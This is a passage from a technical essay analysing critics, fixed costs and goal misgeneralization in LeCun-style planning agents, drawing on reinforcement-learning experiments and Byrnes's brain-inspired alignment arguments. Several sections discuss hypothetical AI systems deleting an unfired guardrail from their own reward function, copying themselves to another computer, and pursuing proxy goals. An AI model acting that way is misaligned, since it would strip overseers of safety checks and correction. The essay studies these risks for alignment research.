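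A forecast also depends on an assumption about how the agent will behave after the plan ends. In the family of planners that includes TD-MPC2, the critic estimates what happens if the fast policy takes over, as Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) explain in *EfficientTDMPC*. A critic trained on past records also relies on everyone else behaving as they did in those records. If an operator always caught the robot's arm before it hit anything, low costs followed even the dangerous states, and the critic will forecast low costs for those states even when the operator is absent.

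### How much of the score the critic supplies

If every future step costs the same amount, c, the total discounted cost is c/(1 − g), and the part within a horizon of H steps is c(1 − g^H)/(1 − g). The critic supplies the rest, which is a share g^H of the score. With g = 0.99, that share is 86% for a horizon of 15 steps and 37% for a horizon of 100. With g = 0.997, it is 96% for a horizon of 15 steps.

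These settings are realistic. MuZero uses a discount of 0.997 on Atari games and trains its world model to predict five steps ahead. It runs 50 simulations before each move, each adding one predicted state, so the search can look at most 50 steps ahead. DreamerV3, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), predicts 15 steps ahead with a discount of about 0.997. It uses these predictions to train a fast policy rather than to plan each action. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, according to *DepState-JEPA* (2026), which reuses its planner. The value-guided planner looks 64 to 100 steps ahead and uses a discount of 0.98 or 0.93, depending on the version.

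| System | Horizon in steps (H) | Discount (g) | Share beyond the horizon (g^H) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero on Atari, length of training predictions | 5 | 0.997 | 99% |
| MuZero on Atari, deepest possible search | 50 | 0.997 | 86% |
| DreamerV3 | 15 | 0.997 | 96% |
| TD-MPC2, if g = 0.99 | 3 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Value-guided JEPA, ordinary distance | 64 to 100 | 0.98 | 27% to 13% |
| Value-guided JEPA, directed distance | 64 to 100 | 0.93 | 1% or less |

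In the value-guided planner, the critic alone determines the choice of plan, because the learned value is the whole planning cost and no fixed term scores the steps within the horizon. The last two rows wrongly make its influence look minimal.

The figure for DreamerV3 is slightly too low. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the formula for DreamerV3's training target, which blends in the critic's estimate at every imagined step as well as at the end. With DreamerV3's blending weight of 0.95, the critic's share under constant cost is about 97%.

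MuZero relies on learned estimates even where a fixed rule could replace them. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, used the true result whenever its search reached the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues dropped this, so MuZero always uses the network's value, even when the game is over. MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 also use a trained network to predict the reward for each step. LeCun's planner would instead apply the fixed formula for his intrinsic cost to every predicted state, so this cost would influence plans more directly than the reward does in these systems.

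But his formula for the total cost works against this advantage, because it adds the critic's output to the intrinsic cost at every predicted state, not just the last one. If the cost is a constant c, a critic that forecasts a single later cost supplies half of the total. Under the same assumption, if the critic forecasts the discounted sum of later costs, with discount factor g, each state contributes c from the intrinsic cost and c/(1 − g) from the critic, so the critic's share is 1/(2 − g). At g = 0.99 that is 99%, and a longer horizon doesn't reduce it. An engineer would probably correct this by using the critic only at the last state or by having the configurator give it less weight.

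The critic can supply most of a plan's score without determining which plan is chosen. If two plans lead to equally good futures, the critic adds the same number to both, and the fixed cost determines the choice. A guardrail penalty of 1,000 within the horizon will also outweigh most of the critic's forecasts. The critic's share of the score indicates how much its errors can matter. If a plan's total cost is 100 and the critic's share is 86%, a 10% error in the critic's part is 8.6, more than half of the 14 that the planner computes itself. At a share of 37%, the same relative error is 3.7, compared with the 63 that the planner computes.

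### A correct cost and a wrong critic

Suppose a kitchen robot has an intrinsic cost that is exactly right. Touching a hot plate costs 10, whatever the plate looks like. In the robot's training kitchen, every hot plate is red and nothing else is. A simple linear critic forecasts the cost from two features, each either 0 or 1:

TC = w₁ × hot + w₂ × red

Both weights start at 0. After each example, training adds a quarter of the error to the weight of every feature that is present. The first hot plate gives an error of 10, so both weights rise to 2.5. At the next hot plate, the forecast is 5 and the error is 5, so they rise to 3.75. They approach 5 each, and with those weights every forecast in the training kitchen is correct. Weights of 10 and 0, in either order, would fit the data just as well. The split is even because both weights start at 0 and training treats the features alike.

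Now the robot moves to a kitchen with black hot plates. One plan ends with its gripper just above such a plate, a step before contact, so the fixed cost of every predicted state is 0. The critic estimates the cost after that point at 5. A detour has an effort cost of 7 and leads to no further cost. The planner chooses the first plan because its total is lower, and the robot then touches the plate, which incurs a cost of 10.

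The cost was specified correctly here, but the critic learned to treat redness as a partial proxy for heat. Its forecast held in training and failed elsewhere, so this is goal misgeneralization. Neural networks are not linear, and how they divide credit between features that always occur together depends on their architecture and training, but they also make this kind of mistake. For example, agents trained on the video game CoinRun head for the end of the level even after the coin has been moved elsewhere.

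The mistake is easy to correct with data that separate heat from colour. A burn on a black plate would do this, and so would a harmless example, such as a cold red plate with a cost of 0. Training on the cold red plate along with the hot red ones drives the weight on heat to 10 and the weight on redness to 0. Because LeCun's agent contains its own cost formula, engineers can simulate plates of every colour and use the formula to calculate the costs, so the robot doesn't have to touch any. This helps only with coincidences that somebody thought to vary, and only if the learned representation encodes that a black plate is hot.

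Planning one step further would also have prevented the burn, because the fixed cost would have added 10 to the plan's total and the robot would have taken the detour. The critic's errors matter most when the harm comes after the last step the planner considers.

### Cost terms that have never fired

In July 2026, Byrnes described a more extreme case. He argued that in most versions of model-based reinforcement learning, a component of the reward function that has never fired does not influence the agent's current goals.

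The linear critic shows why if we add a third feature, which is 1 when a child is within reach of a hot pan, and add a guardrail term of 1,000 for scalding a child to the intrinsic cost. If the robot has worked only in kitchens without children, this feature has been 0 in every stored state. Training changes a weight only when its feature is present, so the third weight is still 0, and the critic predicts no extra cost for a plan that ends with a child reaching for the pan. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 1,000,000 changes nothing, because neither penalty appears in the training data. A neural network might not output exactly 0 for such a scene, but its forecast would depend on the stored states the scene resembles, not on the term the designers wrote.

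Byrnes also concludes that a sufficiently capable agent that understands its own construction might rewrite its reward function to delete a guardrail component that has not yet fired, because that component does not yet affect what the agent wants. The guardrail would then be missing if the agent later met a situation that would have triggered it. No experiment has shown this, and the planners built so far for robots and simulated tasks do not model their own code.

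The claim holds only in part for LeCun's architecture. His planner doesn't have to learn what the guardrail penalizes, so a plan that shows the child being scalded within the horizon gets a cost of 1,000 from the start. The claim applies much better to MuZero or TD-MPC2, whose reward predictors also learn only from rewards that have occurred. In LeCun's design, the problem arises beyond the horizon, where the planner relies on the critic alone to predict costs. A plan to delete the guardrail would incur no cost if no state within the horizon triggered the guardrail and the critic predicted no later cost.

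The memory in LeCun's architecture also offers a partial remedy, because it stores imagined states along with real ones. If a planner considers swinging a pan past a child, computes a cost of 1,000 and rejects the plan, the critic gains a training example without anyone being hurt. Real experience would teach the critic little about a guardrail that works well, because the robot would rarely enter the states that the guardrail penalizes. Engineers could add rehearsals of rare dangers, provided that the world model predicts them correctly. It may not predict a child accurately if the robot has never recorded one.

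### Planning without a critic

Removing the critic would remove these errors. The LeWM planner of Maes and colleagues has no critic and relies on latent distance to a goal image. Several papers from 2026 suggest how much is lost by planning without a critic.

Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, kept a trained LeWM frozen and changed the planning cost. They had noticed that latent distance says little about progress when the goal is far away. For a state k steps before the goal, the average squared distance is

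D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k)

where q(k) measures how strongly the state and the goal vary together, and B(k) collects the averages and spreads of the two. Neither changes much at large k, so a state 100 steps from the goal looks about as distant as one 105 steps away. Yu and Ye trained a small network on triples of states from recorded trajectories, an anchor, a nearer state and a farther one, with the loss

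max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far))

This loss is zero when the learned distance d to the far state exceeds the distance to the near one by at least a margin m. The network learns only the order of states in time, without any rewards.

| Task | LeWM, latent distance | LeWM, learned distance | Three-level planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 18.0% | 58.7% | 73.3% |
| FourRoom | 40.7% | 78.7% | 96.0% |
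| Push-T | 40.0% | 51.3% | 17.3% |
| Cube | 32.0% | 63.3% | 60.0% |
| Average | 32.7% | 63.0% | 61.7% |

The comparison on Cube is harder to interpret because Yu and Ye also shortened the horizon there, from four predicted steps to two. In the navigation tasks, AntMaze and FourRoom, the horizon of 23 predicted steps was already longer than the typical expert's route to the goal, so the planner could in principle have found the whole route without a forecast. The learned distance evidently helped it search by scoring partly correct plans better than useless ones. A critic can therefore help even when the horizon is long enough to reach the goal.

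Yu and Ye also tried averaging the learned distance over every predicted state instead of only the last one or two. Success on Cube fell to 4.0%. To move a cube, the arm must first approach and grasp it, and the states along the way are still far from the goal, so averaging penalized plans that passed through them. LeCun's formula, which adds the critic's output at every step, could have the same problem.

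The three-level planner in the table plans in larger steps at its higher levels, as LeCun also proposes, instead of using a learned distance. It did better on both navigation tasks and much worse on Push-T. It needs about 22 million extra parameters, compared with 0.18 million for the learned distance. Larger steps also leave less of the cost for the critic to estimate. At g = 0.99, 86% of the cost lies beyond a horizon of fifteen ordinary steps, but 22% lies beyond fifteen steps that each cover ten ordinary ones.

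Results for the value-guided planner are more mixed. Directed distance raised its success rate from 55% to 71% and from 89% to 96% in two versions of a task with a wall and a door, and from 54% to 63% in mazes. With ordinary distance, its success rate in the mazes was 49%. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* attributes part of the remaining error to distant goals, which are rare in training and give a weak signal. When a goal is d steps away, being one step farther from it adds only g^d to the planner's cost. At g = 0.98 and d = 100 that is 0.13, which a small error in the network can easily hide. A critic is thus least accurate about the distant future, where the planner has no other information.

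Some failures of critic-free planners have other causes. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied planners that push a block towards a goal while looking 25 steps ahead. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of the failures were stalls, in which the block stayed put while the world model predicted progress. They examined 64 stalls in detail for one block shape. In 45% of these, none of the simple plans they tried would have lowered the true cost by even 5%, so a better cost might have helped. But in 98% of the 64 stalls, the world model was too optimistic about staying put, and a critic would not correct that error. With some extra training before deployment, storing the model's recent prediction errors gave most of the benefit of retraining the model during the task.

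A more accurate forecast does not always make a better planning cost. Bai and Xiong (2026), in *Temporal-Distance-JEPA*, also circulated as *Progress-JEPA*, trained a network on the number of steps between states in demonstrations. On Push-T, its output had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.65 for LeWM's latent distance. They still planned with plain latent distance on Push-T and Cube, where success depends on exact contact between objects. The extra training did improve the representation, and success on Cube rose by 14.2 percentage points. Step counts are also imperfect labels, because a slow demonstrator makes two nearby states look far apart.

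An engineer could instead try to make the critic unimportant by planning over a much longer horizon. Under constant cost, reducing the critic's share to 5% takes 298 steps at g = 0.99 and 997 steps at g = 0.997, and the world model would have to be accurate over that whole distance. By the formula LeCun uses against language models, a model with a 1% chance of a serious error at each step would complete 298 steps without one only 5% of the time. The formula is as doubtful here as it is for language models, but experience with real systems also favours short horizons. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2022) starts training with a horizon of one step and lengthens it gradually, because the early model's errors would otherwise dominate the plan. On Atari, MuZero stopped improving at around 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that this may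 have been because its model was inaccurate.

How much an agent loses without a critic therefore depends on how quickly its actions cause harm. A robot arm can hit someone within seconds, so a fixed guardrail can catch that harm within a short planning horizon. If a robot leaves a gas tap slightly open, the harm comes an hour later, and a planner with a short horizon and no critic would give that plan the same guardrail cost as closing the tap. The learned distances in these experiments would not help, because they estimate the time to a goal and contain no information about gas. A guardrail against slow harm needs its own forecast of that harm. LeCun's critic is a sum of submodules, so engineers could train one submodule for each guardrail and test its predictions separately from the agent's progress on its task.

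## Experiments on goal misgeneralization in actors, critics and model-based agents

Real trained agents have made the same kind of mistake as the invented kitchen robot that mistakes redness for heat. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents on video games with a correct reward, then moved or replaced the object that earned it. The agents kept their skills but used them to go somewhere else. These agents had no world model and did not plan, but each had a critic, and the test of that critic is the most relevant to LeCun's design.

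### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

An agent that earns little reward in a new setting may be lost, or it may be competently pursuing something else. Langosco and colleagues separate these cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that it was steering towards some goal, R. The other is that it was following an unoptimized policy, which they call a device, d: a rule that maps observations to actions without serving any goal. Each explanation gets a probability, averaged over all the goals or devices it allows:

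p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over goals R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over devices d

Here η is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt exceeds p_dev on average over its paths. The same calculation shows which goal best explains a path.

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. One type of path led straight to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. Its negative log probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so the path was about eight million times as likely under the agent explanation. Another type wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorized route. The device explanation fitted this type better, and the probability that the path came from an agent with a goal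 was 7%.

The definition works on clear cases, but it requires a list of possible goals with prior probabilities, and the sums become intractable in larger environments. Langosco and colleagues inferred goals in the video games from where the agents went. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) uses criteria that are easier to apply. The agent must behave badly in the new setting, visibly keep its skills, and score almost perfectly on some other nontrivial task.

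### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy network (the actor) alongside a critic. They trained most agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so the agents could not succeed by memorizing a few layouts.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the coin was at a random accessible place, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Moving right had earned full reward in training and was apparently easier to learn than going to the coin.

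A maze agent learned a similar proxy goal. During training, its reward was a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. In further runs, the cheese's position varied within a region around that corner during training, and the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.

In the next maze, the agent was trained to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so position was no longer a clue. In the test, it had to choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it could reach the gem only by passing through the line. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because "find yellow things" and "find diagonal lines" had earned identical rewards in training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting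 Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

In the last game, the agent got a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

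The agent treated the keys as an end rather than a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a related case in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Its learned reward function rewarded states close to real reward, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. LeCun's total cost formula could produce the same behaviour, because it counts the critic's forecast at every step and so favours plans that stay in a promising state.

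### The critic and the actor fail differently

The CoinRun critic predicts future reward, so a high value corresponds to a low predicted cost in LeCun's design. Langosco and colleagues ran it on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A critic that had learned the purpose of the game would have valued a coin in the middle of a level highly, because collecting it earned the same 10 points there. Maps of the pixels that most affected the value also highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. Like the kitchen robot's critic, this one had learned a proxy from a correct reward.

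The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value peaked just to the left of the wall, where the rewarded coin used to be, and fell once the agent passed through. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right, whereas an actor seeking the critic's highest value would have stayed at the wall or come back to it.

The actor could depart from the critic because PPO uses the critic only in training, to judge whether an action turned out better than expected. In its simplest form, this judgement is

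A = r + g·V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward for the action, g is the discount, and V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's values before and after it. A positive A makes the actor more likely to repeat the action, and a negative A makes it less likely.

Suppose g = 0.9 and an agent is two steps from the coin. A correct critic values this state at 9, the state one step closer at 10, and the state one step farther at 8.1. Moving right gives A = 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0, which is as good as expected, and moving left gives A = 0.9 × 8.1 − 9 = −1.71. A critic that values closeness to the wall gives the same numbers, because in training the coin is always at the wall. The actor therefore receives the same corrections from either critic, and they fit "move right" as well as "get the coin". No training level contains anything beyond the wall, so the actor never learns what to do there.

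A correct critic would therefore not guarantee a correct actor, as Langosco and colleagues point out, although they did not test this by training an actor with a correct critic. In their networks, the actor and critic share the layers that process the image, so a correct critic might help indirectly. If the critic needed those layers to detect coins, the actor would also receive information about coins, but its training would still not favor going to a coin over going to the wall.

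LeCun's planner uses the critic when choosing an action. If the world model correctly predicts that the wall is permeable, but the critic assigns 9 to the state before the wall and 6 to the state beyond it, the planner stops at the wall. If engineers replace the critic with a correct one, the planner goes for the coin without any retraining, provided that the world model is accurate and the search finds the route. Planning therefore removes the disagreement between actor and critic, but it also makes the agent act on the critic's mistakes.

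The disagreement can return if a trained policy guides the search. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found that MuZero's learned model evaluates policies poorly if they differ much from the ones that collected its data, and that its policy network helps by keeping the search where the model is more accurate. A policy that had learned only to move right could similarly keep a search from considering a coin. DreamerV3 is more exposed to this problem because a trained actor picks its actions.

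A fixed cost term that favoured touching coins would give LeCun's agent some protection that the CoinRun agent lacked, but only within the planning horizon and only if the learned representation contained the coin.

### What the trained networks represent

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found signs that a CoinRun agent's representation omits the coin. The agent could ask a mentor, a second agent trained on levels with moved coins, to take over. Help improved its results, but when it asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it mostly did so at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin, and this worked less well than asking at random moments.

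To find out why, they trained two networks on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The network that received the game image had the agent ask 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation, taken from the next-to-last layer of its policy network. It had the agent ask 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. If the representation lacks information about the coin, no fixed cost computed from it could guide an agent to the coin.

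The agent learned that representation by training on reward, which never required it to tell the coin from the wall. LeCun's encoder learns from prediction instead, so it might retain information about the coin, though an object that covers a few pixels contributes little to prediction error.

The maze agents did represent their goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the upper right. They examined its choice in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had not simply replaced the goal of reaching the cheese with that of reaching the corner. The three distances between the cheese, the corner and the fork in the route predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy.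 The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the analysis controlled for the number of steps to get there.

Mini and colleagues also found that 11 of the 128 channels at one point in the network tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with cheese in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations by hand was often enough to send the agent towards a chosen spot.

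The two games probably differ because an agent gains from tracking cheese that moves around within a region, but not from tracking a coin that is always beside the same wall. The maze results also suggest that checking a few scenes could give engineers false confidence in a critic. An agent that pursues the intended goal in most mazes and a proxy in the rest can easily pass such a check.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in such preferences. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then another, and offered them choices between pairs of objects in 276 test environments. A model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for 89.7% of held-out pairs. Agents still valued features of the first goal after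 training on the second, and already valuing one feature made it harder for them to learn a new one. If critics behave in the same way, a preference learned from a coincidence in early training could persist in an agent that keeps learning for years, as LeCun wants his agents to do.

### Changing what training contains

The most direct remedy is to include training levels in which the proxy fails. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further.

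Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, with two theorems and a set of experiments, that a small share of distinguishing levels in training does not always suffice. They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than C below the best possible. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment, with returns scaled from 0 to 1.

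Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes average return and in practice stops within a small distance ε of the best average. If α ≤ ε, some policy meets that standard in training but, in deployment, pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best true return by more than βC. For example, with α = ε = 0.01, an agent that ignores the cheese in every distinguishing level loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If all deployment levels are distinguishing and C = 0.8, it loses more than 0.8 in deployment. The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't establish how often training will produce one.

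The other theorem is about minimax regret. Regret, G, is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's return. An adversary chooses the mix of levels, Λ, on which the agent's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy, π, that keeps even this regret low:

minimize over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

An ideal policy that can see the whole level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on the adversary's mix of levels, and so on every other mix, including the one in deployment. It therefore cannot lose much by pursuing a proxy, however rare the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal were in the original training set.

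Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three grid worlds. Ordinary training generalized correctly only above a certain share of distinguishing levels:

| Environment | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect more keys than the chests require | About 10% |

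They compared it with two methods that approximate the adversary. One replays levels on which the agent has had high regret, and the other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to those levels. Both worked at a share of 1% in the first environment. When a program calculated the best possible return for each level, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

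Real tasks rarely have such a program. On the keys and chests task, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it instead estimated the best possible return from the agent's best past attempt. The agent rarely gets a high return by luck on levels with few chests, so ACCEL underestimated the agent's regret on the levels it needed. An adversary also cannot replay levels that never occur, so when the training set had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

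The approach assumes that designers can train the agent in situations that distinguish the intended goal from a proxy, and that the reward is correct in those situations. LeCun's architecture suits the first assumption, since engineers could simulate such situations and score them with the built-in cost formula, as with the hot plates. But the formula is most likely to be wrong in situations its designers did not foresee, and the adversary would then train the agent on that error. More varied training may also favour reward-seeking, if the hypothesis from *Physics of RL* is right.

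Because the original training data cannot settle which goal the designers meant, other proposed remedies rely on a person, a language model or a new example to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo recordings of a maze agent. In 80% of their queries, it pointed out that the cheese and its location were indistinguishable in training. It then compared pairs of runs in mazes with the cheese moved, and they trained a new reward model on its preferences for use in the last third of the agent's training. Test reward rose for seven of the ten sizes of the region where the cheese was placed in training, but not when the cheese had always been in one spot. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, trains several models and then selects the most appropriate one.

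### From small games to large agents

These experiments show that a correct reward can train a competent agent to pursue the wrong goal. Small games suit these experiments because researchers can control exactly how the intended and wrong goals coincide during training, run hundreds of agents, and examine the network's internals afterwards.

These experiments can't show how often goal misgeneralization happens in large agents. The researchers built in the coincidences deliberately, and the networks were trained without prior knowledge of coins or cheese. A model pretrained on large amounts of text and video might infer the intended goal as a person would. But richer environments contain more proxies, and a more capable agent would pursue a wrong goal more effectively. The percentages differ even between small games. In CoinRun 2% was enough, while two of the grid worlds needed about 10%.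 The maze agent of Langosco and colleagues favoured colour over shape, whereas Brown and Young's agents mostly favoured shape.

### Tests on agents with learned world models

No one appears to have published a test like CoinRun for Dreamer, MuZero, TD-MPC2 or a JEPA planner. In such a test, the intended goal and a proxy require different behavior, and researchers record which one the agent pursues. Existing tests of these agents measure whether they still succeed when something changes.

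*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for LeCun's side. Its planner, PLDM, learns a world model from recordings without rewards and minimizes the latent distance to a goal state. After training on as few as five maze layouts, PLDM could find its way through new ones, where five methods that learn policies failed. Reversing the sign of the cost also made it flee from a pursuer, with no further training. A user supplies PLDM's goal at test time, so the agent has no learned goal that could misgeneralize. This is an advantage of a fixed cost, though the paper shows it only for a moving point in simple simulated worlds.

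Changes in appearance cause more trouble. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) used *stable-worldmodel*, a test platform that LeCun co-developed, to alter one feature at a time in Push-T, a task in which the agent, a small disc, pushes a block.

| Change | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Colour of the agent | 12.0% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Colour of the background | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
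| Shape of the agent | 26.0% | 52.0% | 18.0% |
| Shape of the block | 12.0% | 14.0% | 8.0% |

A success rate doesn't show why a planner failed. The planner may have lost the ability to push the block, or it may have skilfully reduced the latent distance by matching something other than the block's position. The world model's prediction errors don't distinguish these two cases either, since they were similar in successful and failed attempts.

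Other studies also test agents under changed conditions without separating a proxy from the intended goal. *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) tested MuZero this way on new game levels. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that changed backgrounds cut DINO-WM's performance by 10% to 40%, and *CF-JEPA* (2026) reports that two irrelevant moving objects can make LeWM's representation collapse even if they were present in training. In *Tape* (2026), which changes the rules of a simulated world, an agent modelled on DreamerV3 succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 18.7% for a planner that knew the true rules. These last three results look like losses of skill.

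Making an agent more capable would not necessarily correct its goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with a learned world model and a systematically biased learned reward model. Improving the world model can make the planner pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The same reasoning applies to a planner with a biased critic. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that adding a component that rejects bad targets can reduce goal misgeneralization in agents that set their own targets, but this component is also learned.

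The missing test would take few resources. Researchers could build a CoinRun planner with a fixed term that rewards touching the coin and a critic trained only on levels where the coin is at the wall, then move the coin to places within and beyond the planning horizon. If LeCun is right about fixed costs, the planner should collect coins within the horizon. When the coin is beyond it, the fixed term can't affect the plan, so the planner should head for the wall if its critic resembles the one Langosco and colleagues tested.

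## Innate rewards and learned values in the brain

Animals may combine a fixed cost with a trained critic, and LeCun modeled his design on the brain. In passages that Byrnes quotes in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala. He suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger come from brain structures that work like the intrinsic cost, and that fear and elation come from structures that anticipate outcomes, as the critic does. Many people are kind, so the comparison gives some hope that fixed rewards and learned values can together produce a well-meaning agent.

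*New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes's summary of his series, describes the human brain as running a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented for machines. Its hardwired reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, is mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Byrnes calls this part the Steering Subsystem. The cortex and several other regions form the Learning Subsystem, which starts with little knowledge and learns throughout life.

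Neuroscientists disagree about this account. When a reader of Byrnes's December 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* asked why he believes the brain does reinforcement learning at all, Byrnes replied that the idea is controversial and that much depends on how broadly one defines "reinforcement learning".

### The Steering Subsystem and the thought assessors

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes explains how the two subsystems communicate. The cortex produces thoughts, which can include what an animal perceives, what it is doing and what it expects to happen next. Trained predictors, which he calls thought assessors, each turn a thought into a single number. One predicts valence, or how strongly the Steering Subsystem will favour or oppose the thought. Byrnes identifies this predictor with the critic in reinforcement learning. Hundreds of smaller assessors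 predict bodily reactions such as salivation, nausea or a racing heart.

The Steering Subsystem has direct access to some senses, including taste and pain, but it cannot read the cortex's model of the world. Nearly all its information about the future comes from the thought assessors. It combines their predictions with the state of the body to produce the actual valence, which determines whether the animal acts on the thought. The actual valence is often just the valence predictor's estimate. Byrnes counts part of the amygdala among the thought assessors, so on his account the structure that LeCun compares to his fixed cost is partly learned.

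If Byrnes is right, the brain partly solves the rotating encoder problem, because the Steering Subsystem contains no formula that depends on the cortex's changing representations. When salt reaches the tongue, hardwired taste circuits provide the correct signal, and training adjusts whichever predictor should have predicted it. If the cortex later represents salt differently, the predictor makes mistakes until it relearns. Engineers do much the same when they refit a hazard readout to thermometer readings after every update. The method works for salt because the tongue can measure it, but no sense organ measures another person's happiness.

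### One learning episode

Suppose a hungry child eats a chocolate from a tin for the first time. Her taste nerves signal sugar to the brainstem, hardwired circuits combine this signal with her hunger, and the Steering Subsystem issues a valence of 8 on an arbitrary scale. Her valence predictor had assigned 0 to the thought of eating from the tin. If it corrects half of its error each time, it predicts 4 after the first chocolate and 6 after the second. Her world model also changes, because she now knows what the tin contains.

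The next afternoon, she thinks of walking to the kitchen and opening the tin. She isn't tasting anything sweet yet, so the plan's appeal comes from the learned estimate of 6, and she goes. If her parents have since refilled the tin with bitter baking chocolate, the innate signal corrects the estimate only after she takes a bite. After many trips, some of the value attaches to the walk itself, and she may go to the kitchen without thinking of chocolate.

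Byrnes uses this division to explain two kinds of alignment failure in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He calls reward misspecification outer misalignment. An innate signal that rewards sugar is an example if the aim was good nutrition. He calls goal misgeneralization inner misalignment, and it occurs in the learned value, as with the baking chocolate. Correcting the learned value after the first bite is soon enough for the child, but a correction after the act would come too late for an agent that planned to copy itself to another computer or edit its own reward function.

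His clearest human example is an addictive drug. The innate circuits would reward taking it, but many people refuse to try it because addiction is bad by their learned values. Others change what their innate circuits will reward to match their learned values. A person with an alcohol problem may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effect of opioids. Most of us would approve, but the programmer of a reward function would see this as an agent rewriting that function.

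LeCun's planner would handle the drug differently, because it applies the fixed cost to predicted states. If the world model predicted the pleasure, that would lower the plan's total cost, and only a high enough cost later in the plan or in the critic's forecast could outweigh it. His agent would therefore follow its designers' formula more closely than people follow their innate rewards, even where the formula is wrong.

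### A lever that predicts salt

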